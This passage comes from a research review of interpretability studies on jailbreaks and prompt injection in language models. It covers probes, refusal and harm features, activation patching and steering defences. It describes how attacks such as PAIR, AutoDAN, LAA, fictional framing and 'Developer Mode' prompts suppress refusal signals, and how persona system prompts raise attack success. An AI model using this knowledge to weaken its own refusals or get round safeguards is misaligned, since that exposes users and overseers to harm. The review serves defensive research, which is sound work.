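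The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the hidden states. They acknowledge that their probes could have missed a universal feature. A fixed threshold could also explain part of the drop, as in the tests on unfamiliar datasets, so also reporting the AUC would strengthen the conclusion.

They also used the probes as a defence. While a model was running, they moved its hidden states towards the region that the probe associated with failed attacks. This reduced harmful answers in all the models and worked best when the probe was a small neural network. With those probes, it outperformed one pass of fine-tuning on the same data, with little loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. The probes had therefore learned something that influences the answer, even though it did not transfer well between attack methods.

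### How attacks can share a component and still differ

These results are compatible with the 2024 study by Ball and colleagues, in which the jailbreak vectors of different attacks resembled one another and subtracting one type's vector stopped other types. The two studies make different comparisons. A jailbreak vector is the difference between attacked and plain prompts, while a success probe distinguishes attacked prompts that work from those that don't. A change that appears in every attacked prompt will therefore contribute to the vectors but won't help the probe predict success.

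As an example, suppose two attacks shift the hidden state as follows.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Formatting trick | (2, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |

The two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both attacks raise the first entry by 2. That entry is the same in successes and failures, so it can't predict success. A probe trained on role play would use the second entry, with a threshold of about 2. The second entry is 0 for every formatting prompt, so the probe would label them all as failures.

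Subtracting the role-play average from a successful formatting prompt removes the shared first entry, leaving (0, −2, 3). This would stop an attack that needs the first entry to be high. So the attacks could all depend on a shared change, such as a weaker refusal signal, while the difference between success and failure is specific to each method.

Real attacks probably don't fit this pattern so neatly. In measurements by Chua and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B while the refusal signal was still high, so some methods may not need to weaken it strongly. Within GCG, however, push predicts success to some extent, so the shared part also varies between successes and failures. A direct test would be to train a probe on the refusal direction alone and compare how well it ranks successes above failures for each of the 35 methods.

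### The same attack under different system prompts

Comparing successful attacks with failed ones usually means comparing different texts. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the team behind TLO) largely avoided this by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They compared the default state with five others, each set by a system prompt describing a personality strong in one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

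None of these system prompts made any of the seven models answer plain harmful requests, but they greatly changed how often attacks succeeded. One attack, LAA, uses a model's token probabilities to refine a prompt. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. On Llama 2 13B, the same description left the rate at 14%. Describing an agreeable person cut the success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%.

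Park and colleagues then recorded the hidden state of Llama 2 13B under LAA at the last prompt token, for 50 requests in each of the six states, and trained a linear probe to separate successful from failed attacks. The probe's AUC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three depths they tested, and 0.908 on Llama 2 7B. Each state's average projection onto the probe's direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the state's success rate.

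The correlation adds little to the AUC. Suppose the probe gives successful attacks an average score of s and failed ones an average of f in every state. Then

average score in a state = f + (s − f) × success rate

and the points lie on a straight line. Any probe that separates successes from failures well will produce something close to this, even though no one trained it on the success rates themselves. With only six points, a correlation is also easy to overinterpret.

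The AUC is therefore the more important figure, but it has limits too. The success rates imply about 56 successes among the 300 examples. Each request appears six times, once per state, and the procedure Park and colleagues describe allows the same request to appear in both the training and test portions. The probe could therefore do fairly well by learning which requests tend to succeed. Testing it only on requests left out of training would show how much this contributes to the AUC.

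Park and colleagues tested whether the probe works with unfamiliar system prompts, using 15 role descriptions from a public collection. LAA succeeded on 64% of requests when the role was a philosophy tutor and 4% when it was a performance engineer. The probe trained on the personality prompts had an AUC of 0.890 with these roles, and the correlation between average projection and success rate fell to 0.61. When they trained the probe on the role descriptions instead, the AUC was 0.943 and the correlation was 0.85. They acknowledge that the probe may have picked up features specific to each collection of prompts.

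The probe's AUC of 0.890 on system prompts absent from its training data is still far better than guessing. But the attack and the requests stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the probe works on unseen attacks, where the probes of Kirch and colleagues failed. Park and colleagues call the probe's direction "refusal-related", but they trained the probe on successful and failed attacks rather than on harmful and harmless requests. They don't claim that the direction causes attacks to succeed.

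### Images added to a harmful request

Researchers can also keep the request fixed by testing models that accept images as well as text. Adding an image, even a blank one, can make such a model answer a harmful request that it would refuse as text alone. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in three vision-language models of 7 to 19 billion parameters.

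They sorted harmful requests with images into those the model answered and those it refused, and averaged the last token's hidden states in each group. The jailbreak direction, u, is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. For each request, they measured the change caused by the image by subtracting the hidden state for the text alone from the one for the text with the image. The projection of this change onto u is the jailbreak-related shift, and the cosine between the change and u is the normalised shift.

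In the middle and later layers of LLaVA 1.5 7B, the shift was larger for jailbroken requests than for refused ones, and close to zero for harmless requests with images. The normalised shift tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. In the same layers, the position of the hidden state along the jailbreak direction also separated jailbroken from refused requests, with an AUC above 0.85. This held for five datasets, although the direction was computed from only one of them, HADES. Directions computed from different datasets and types of image had cosine similarities above 0.7.

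Unlike the text attacks that Kirch and colleagues studied, these attacks seem to share a direction that predicts success on new data, possibly because adding an image is a much narrower kind of change than 35 ways of rewriting a prompt. However, Wei and colleagues sorted the requests only by how the model answered with the image. The model might have answered some of the "jailbroken" requests without the image, and a large shift would not explain those answers.

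In two further experiments, the researchers compared averages. They first covered images with different amounts of noise, and the average shift and the success rate rose together as more of the harmful content became visible. They then ranked the five images that HADES supplies for each request by how well they matched the request's text, using CLIP, a model that scores the similarity of images and text. Better-matching images produced larger average shifts and more successful attacks. Every rank contained the same requests, so easier requests can't explain this result.

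Wei and colleagues also built a defence that subtracts the shift along the jailbreak direction whenever the normalised shift exceeds 0.2. On HADES, it reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4% when the images combined a picture and a harmful keyword. The score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image questions, fell only from 32.1 to 31.6. The defence worked less well on LLaVA when the harmful part of the request was only in the image, reducing the attack success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%.

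Many of the jailbroken answers warned about harm or illegality. The first principal component still separated harmful from harmless requests when the attack worked, and the second separated refusals from jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found for some text jailbreaks.

### Differences between models

Hidden states can also help predict whether jailbreaks that work on one model will work on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It reports that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models had similar hidden states. None of the 380 model pairs had both high similarity and poor transfer, although strong jailbreaks also transferred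 between some dissimilar models.

This prediction is about pairs of models, which could still differ greatly on particular prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared separate pretraining runs and found that even models with the same training recipe can differ. A threshold or probe fitted to one model may therefore need refitting for another, even if both were built the same way.

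### What counts as success for a single prompt

Predictions for single prompts also depend on how researchers define success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that put the request in a language with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. A probe trained on the first set of labels would learn to predict success from the hidden states for such languages, while a probe trained on the second would learn to predict failure, and both could be highly accurate on their own labels.

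Whether a request counts as a success also depends on how many answers researchers sample. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unaltered harmful request, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They counted a request as a success if any of its answers passed, and the success rate was 100% with phrase matching and 50% with the language model as judge. A study with one answer per request would record many of these successes as failures. It would be better to train a probe to predict the share of sampled answers that are harmful. Measuring that share requires many answers per prompt and a judge checked against human labels.

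## Which internal changes cause the model to comply

One way to test whether a shift causes an attack to succeed is to undo part of the shift and check whether the model refuses again. The tests of this kind described so far made broad changes, such as blocking attention to a suffix, subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token or restoring the refusal direction. In other studies, researchers look for a small set of changes that is enough to restore refusal, and try to identify what those changes represent.

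### Harm features and refusal features

These studies need smaller units than whole hidden states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few parts:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed vector that represents one feature, its activation a is the feature's strength, and b is a constant vector. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but training keeps almost all the activations at zero for any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which its activation is highest. One feature might respond to mentions of violence and another to requests for computer code.

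Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They then compared an ordinary run on a harmful request with a run in which they had removed the refusal direction. Let m be the probability of the first token of the compliant answer minus the probability of "I", which usually opens a refusal. For each feature,

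estimated effect = (change in m per unit of activation) × (activation in edited run − activation in ordinary run)

Suppose a feature's activation is 5 in the ordinary run and 1 in the edited one, and each extra unit lowers m by 0.1. The estimated effect is then −0.1 × (1 − 5) = 0.4. This calculation approximates activation patching without a separate run for every feature. Yeo and colleagues kept the 20 features with the largest effects. When they skipped the first step, the top features in Gemma were often about unrelated things such as creativity or programming syntax.

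The researchers tested the chosen features by multiplying the features' activations by a negative number, which they call clamping. Both models then answered harmful requests that they normally refuse.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and clamping these stopped refusals far more effectively than clamping the rest. The researchers therefore call the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features, based on how widely a feature is shared rather than what it seems to mean.

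Clamping the harm features roughly halved the activation of the refusal features at the chat template tokens, so the refusal features depend partly on the harm features. The next table compares this effect with the effects of two kinds of attack.

| Fall in the activation of refusal features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm features clamped | 48% | 51% |
| Random features clamped | 5% | 19% |
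| Adversarial suffix added | 72% | 35% |
| Disguised requests that succeeded | 73% | 40% |
| Disguised requests that failed | 18% | 10% |

The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features. This makes the comparison fairer, because most features are inactive on a given prompt, and multiplying an activation of zero by a negative number changes nothing. But clamping produces negative activations, which an SAE never produces on its own, so the edited hidden states may be unlike any that a real prompt would cause.

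For the last two rows, Yeo and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite disguised harmful requests in plain words, and kept only those whose plain version the tested model refused. The refusal features fell much further when the disguise worked. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed even in successful attacks (10%), while in Gemma they fell by 49%, mostly at the template tokens. The Llama result fits earlier evidence that some jailbreaks stop a refusal without hiding the harm.

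A classifier trained on plain harmful and harmless requests gave a similar result. It classified only 3% of the successful disguised requests as harmless when it used Llama's full hidden states, but 66% when it used only the refusal features. Most of these requests therefore still resembled harmful ones overall, even though their refusal features looked more like those of harmless requests.

### The effect of each suffix token

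GCG did not work well on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes, taken from a public collection, that present the request as fiction or satire. They added each suffix one token at a time and measured the activation of the refusal features after each token. In their Gemma example, activation fell sharply when the word "fictional" appeared. The most influential words made sense as part of this framing in Gemma but were harder to interpret in Llama.

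Yeo and colleagues then also clamped the harm features at each step. The more the suffix suppressed the refusal features, the less additional effect this clamping had. They suggest that certain suffix tokens affect the refusal features much as clamping the harm features does.

But the same pattern could appear if the suffix and the clamping worked independently. Suppose the refusal features have an activation of 10, and the suffix removes 72% of the current activation while clamping removes 50%. Clamping alone lowers the activation by 5. After the suffix has reduced it to 2.8, clamping lowers it by only 1.4 because there is less left to remove. If the two acted through the same route, clamping after the suffix should remove clearly less than half of what remains.

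The experiments show that suppressing these features is enough to stop a refusal and that successful attacks suppress them. They don't show that the attacks succeed for this reason, because features chosen for their control over refusal will usually be weaker whenever the model complies. To test this, the experiments would have needed to raise the features again during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses.

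### Finding the changes behind one jailbreak

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) applies this kind of test to one jailbreak at a time. Its method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that succeeds. It then looks for a small number of features in the jailbreak run that, when set to their values from the refused run, make the model start its answer as it did when it refused.

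1. **Match the tokens.** The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so LOCA pairs them directly. It repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until it has one for every token of the jailbreak message. A 10-token request paired with a 50-token jailbreak, for example, would have each token repeated five times.
2. **Measure the difference in the output.** LOCA computes the KL divergence between the two prompts' probabilities for the first answer token.
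3. **Estimate the effect of every possible change.** Let h be the jailbreak's hidden state at one token, h′ the matching state from the refused request, v a feature's vector and g the gradient of the divergence with respect to h. The estimated change in the divergence is (g · v) × ((h′ − h) · v).
4. **Make the best change.** LOCA picks the token and feature with the largest estimated reduction. It replaces only the part of h that lies along v with the corresponding part of h′.
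5. **Recompute and repeat.** It calculates the gradients again with this change in place, then chooses the next one.

For example, if g · v is −0.5 and (h′ − h) · v is 2, the predicted change in the divergence is −1. The actual change may differ, because the gradient is accurate only for small movements. Across 28,000 changes in Llama, predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

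Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attack methods. They allowed up to 20 changes in one layer at a time and counted a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matched that of the refused request. The paper gives the sample size for its main experiment as 50 jailbreaks in a figure caption, but as 225 for Llama and 140 for Gemma 3 in the text.

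| Model | Average number of changes | Where refusal returned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6–8 | Early layers, in every case by layer 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | Layer 36 onwards |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | By layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | By layer 10 |

Two earlier methods, including one by Yeo and colleagues, generally failed even after 20 changes. But the test put them at a disadvantage. Each change affected one feature at one token, whereas Yeo and colleagues designed their method to change each chosen feature at every token.

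Kumar and Ahuja also tested simpler versions of LOCA on Gemma 2. The method was less effective when they chose all the changes at the start instead of recalculating the effects, and weaker still when they also averaged the gradients over tokens instead of choosing particular ones. Both features of the full method therefore contribute to its advantage.

### Influence moves to the template tokens

In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message, which includes the text added by the jailbreak. In layer 7 its changes were not strongly concentrated on one type of token, and by layer 15 it mostly changed template tokens. Punctuation marks in the message also remained useful in the middle layers. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern.

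This is direct evidence that the place where an edit can restore refusal moves along the prompt as the model processes it. It agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request, while refusal is clearest at the end of the template. Once attention has carried the relevant information to the template tokens, changing the request has little effect on the first word of the response.

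LOCA worked just as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two messages at random, which is hard to reconcile with a precise word-by-word explanation. They suspect that most tokens of the refused request contain a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. If so, the values that LOCA copies represent something general about the request more than the meaning of a particular word.

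### A case study with two explanations

Kumar and Ahuja examined an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama to operate in a "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to make Llama refuse. The first strengthened a feature at the template's "assistant" token that is normally active after harmful requests. The second weakened a feature at a punctuation mark that is normally active in requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the prompt resemble a harmless programming task.

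In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes to restore the refusal, and they are harder to interpret. The first change weakened a feature at "fabric", part of a word in an instruction to fabricate answers when the model lacks knowledge. The feature responds to generic text with no clear pattern, but the researchers read the change as evidence that the model represented invented details as harmless. The last change strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, the opposite of what their account predicts. They think they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

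The two sets of changes are compatible, because the same influence can take a different form in each layer. But they show that a set is "minimal" only for a particular layer and search. LOCA makes the best available choice at each step, so a different combination of changes might be smaller.

### Limits of the first token and of the features

A match on the first token is a weak test of refusal. Some jailbreaks tell the model to decline first and then give a second, unrestricted answer. Others ask for a numbered list that starts with the Roman numeral "I", the same token that often begins a refusal such as "I cannot". The responses to the refused request and the successful jailbreak can then start with the same token, which leaves LOCA almost nothing to correct. The first word was the same in 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs.

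The opposite error may matter more, because an answer can begin like a refusal without being one, as in Kazei's steering tests. Kumar and Ahuja therefore had a classifier judge full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA left fewer harmful answers than the two earlier methods in every layer. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so it doesn't confirm that six changes are enough to prevent a harmful answer. The rate of harmful answers could also be lower partly because some answers were incoherent.

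In the firearms example, LOCA could choose from more than 600 tokens and over 125,000 features, which gives tens of millions of possible changes. Some combination of these might produce the word "I" without restoring the process that normally leads to refusal. A useful control would patch towards a harmless prompt whose answer also starts with "I". If that took just as few changes, LOCA might be finding ways to produce a word rather than the reason the jailbreak worked.

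The explanations also depend on how well the SAE describes the model. The Gemma SAEs came from base models trained mainly on ordinary text, and Kumar and Ahuja found the Gemma features harder to interpret than those of a Llama SAE trained partly on conversations. Even with Llama, interpreting the early layers was slow and prone to error.

### An experiment in which refusal did not return

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (July 2026) reports a negative result on Llama 2 7B. The researchers used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but describe how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, whose points are the active features and whose lines are the estimated influence between them. They compared each attack's graph with that of a harmless prompt on a related topic. One pair was a question about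 cooking techniques and an attack that moved from cooking to chemistry to explosives.

They called a feature "emergent" if it was active in the attack but had no match in the harmless prompt. In each of the four successful attacks, they set the three most active emergent features to zero, but none of the four answers became a refusal.

The attacks may spread their effects over many features, as the researchers conclude, so that others can compensate when a few are missing. But the result also has simpler explanations. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the total emergent activation. The graphs covered only the first six layers, and at two of those the transcoders captured just 21% and 44% of the variation in the MLP output. The researchers also looked at only the first ten tokens of each answer. One answer they counted as a successful attack began by describing the model as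 responsible and ethical, so it was not always clear whether an attack had succeeded, even before the intervention.

Four attacks is also a very small sample. An intervention that restored refusal half the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing on all four.

The study did find one measure associated with success. The researchers took the 20 strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph, multiplied the influences along each path, and measured how much the product changed under attack. The average change correlated with success at 0.46 over the 30 pairs, and at 0.87 among the ten attacks that moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. When they extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, the overall correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to poor transcoders in the added layers.

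They also infer that jailbreaks bypass the model's safety features rather than switch them off, because the number of suppressed features did not predict success. Their comparison can't establish this, because they measured suppression relative to a harmless question about cooking, which should not activate refusal features. The attack should instead be compared with the plain version of the same harmful request.

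### Patching towards a refusal or setting features to zero

| | LOCA | Attribution-graph study |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | The same request, refused | A harmless prompt on a related topic |
| Change to a feature | Set to its value in the reference run | Set to zero |
| How features are chosen | Estimated effect on the first token, recalculated after each change | Highest activation, ranked once |
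| Changes per attack | Up to 20 | 3 |
| Layers | One at a time, at many depths | The first six |
| Test of refusal | Same first token as the refusal | Refusal phrases in a ten-token answer |

Setting a feature to zero can remove something the attack added, but it can't restore something the attack suppressed. Suppose the model refuses when a harm feature exceeds a code feature by more than 2.5. The two features are 4 and 0 for the plain request, so the model refuses. The jailbreak changes them to 1 and 2, which lowers the difference to −1. Setting the code feature to zero raises the difference only to 1, and restoring the harm feature alone raises it only to 2. The model refuses again only if both changes are made. LOCA's two changes in layer 11 likewise strengthened one feature and weakened another.

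Choosing features one at a time also helps when some of them duplicate each other. If either feature A or feature B is enough to produce the same effect, a single ranking may put both near the top. A method that recalculates after changing one of them can skip the other and choose feature C, which still needs changing.

These differences could easily explain why one method restored refusals and the other didn't, but we can't tell which matters most. The two studies also used different models, attacks and tests of refusal. Experiments with simpler versions of LOCA measure the separate effects of recalculating and of choosing particular tokens, but no comparable experiment measures the effect of patching rather than zeroing. A first step would be to run LOCA on the same four attacks and then set its chosen features to zero.

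The two results also don't have to conflict over whether the cause is concentrated or distributed. LOCA needed six changes on average, and sometimes more, while the attribution-graph study tried three. A jailbreak's effect could be spread over many features even if a few well-chosen changes were enough to make the model refuse again.

### Restoring one feature is rarely enough

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tested both directions in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They chose 50 transcoder features per model that were more active in refused prompts than in harmless ones, then set each to zero. In every model, at least 78% of these features turned one or more refusals into compliance when zeroed. One refusal is a low threshold, but some features had a large effect on their own. Zeroing one feature in Gemma 3 4B removed 82.5% of the refusals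 tested.

They then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the attack succeeded. In three chat models, the rewriting lowered the activation of 20 of the 30 features they examined. In 19 of those 20, other active features also inhibited the feature more strongly than before. But the feature with the largest effect in Gemma 3 4B became 16% more active under attack, so a feature can be necessary for refusal even if a jailbreak doesn't suppress it.

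Swain and Dutta found that restoring a single feature during a successful jailbreak, or reducing the inhibition on it, rarely brought back refusal. This would be expected if a refusal needs several features at once, since removing one can prevent it but restoring one leaves the others missing. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' evidence that stopping a refusal is easier than producing one, and it may explain why LOCA usually needs several changes.

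A defence that has to work on many prompts needs still more changes. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the SAE features at the tokens of a harmful request with and without jailbreak text around it. They selected the features that changed most consistently and reversed the average change while the model ran. Across four models and 13 attacks, effective protection often required tens to hundreds of features. LOCA can use fewer because it selects them for a single jailbreak.

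Their edit has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, yet it balanced safety and usefulness better than steering with the ordinary average difference. The advantage must come from leaving out parts of the shift that don't help to restore refusal. The main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak failures confirmed to contain usable harmful help, is designed to measure both whether a repair works and whether it has side effects like this.

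Even an edit that reliably changes a behaviour may miss other ways the model can produce it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes a causal handle, a set of features that changes the behaviour when edited, from a complete bottleneck, which the model must use to produce the behaviour. The features found by Yeo and colleagues and by LOCA are causal handles, but neither study shows that they are complete bottlenecks.

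### Replacing the whole state in prompt injection

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* They gave five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters the role of a customer service agent, then sent messages telling them to abandon it. When a model complied, they replaced its entire hidden state in one layer, at the last prompt token, with the average state from runs in which it had resisted.

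In the main tests, this reversed compliance in 77 to 92% of cases at the best layer, which was always in the last 40% of the network. Replacements in earlier layers had little effect, although a probe on Qwen3 4B could detect the attack with at least 80% accuracy in the first layer. A probe can therefore detect an attack many layers before a change at the last token affects the answer.

Wen and colleagues also used prompts that the model sometimes complied with and sometimes resisted across several sampled answers. Replacing the state with the average resistant state raised the probability of resistance from 57% to 93%, while the average compliant state left it nearly unchanged at 54%. A random vector of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depended on the new state's content, and differences between prompts can't explain it.

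Early layers may matter even though changing only the last token has a weak effect there. At that stage, the information that will determine the answer may still be at the message's tokens, and attention can overwrite the change at the last token. LOCA restored refusals in Llama's early layers by changing tokens in the message itself. To find where compliance is decided, researchers would need to patch those tokens as well.

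The result was also much weaker outside the customer service tests. On two collections of more varied attacks, the best replacement reversed only about 12% of cases. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it reversed 43%, but a random vector did equally well. Wen and colleagues suggest that averaging over many topics had blurred the resistant state. Pairing each successful injection with a failed one in the same document would avoid that problem.
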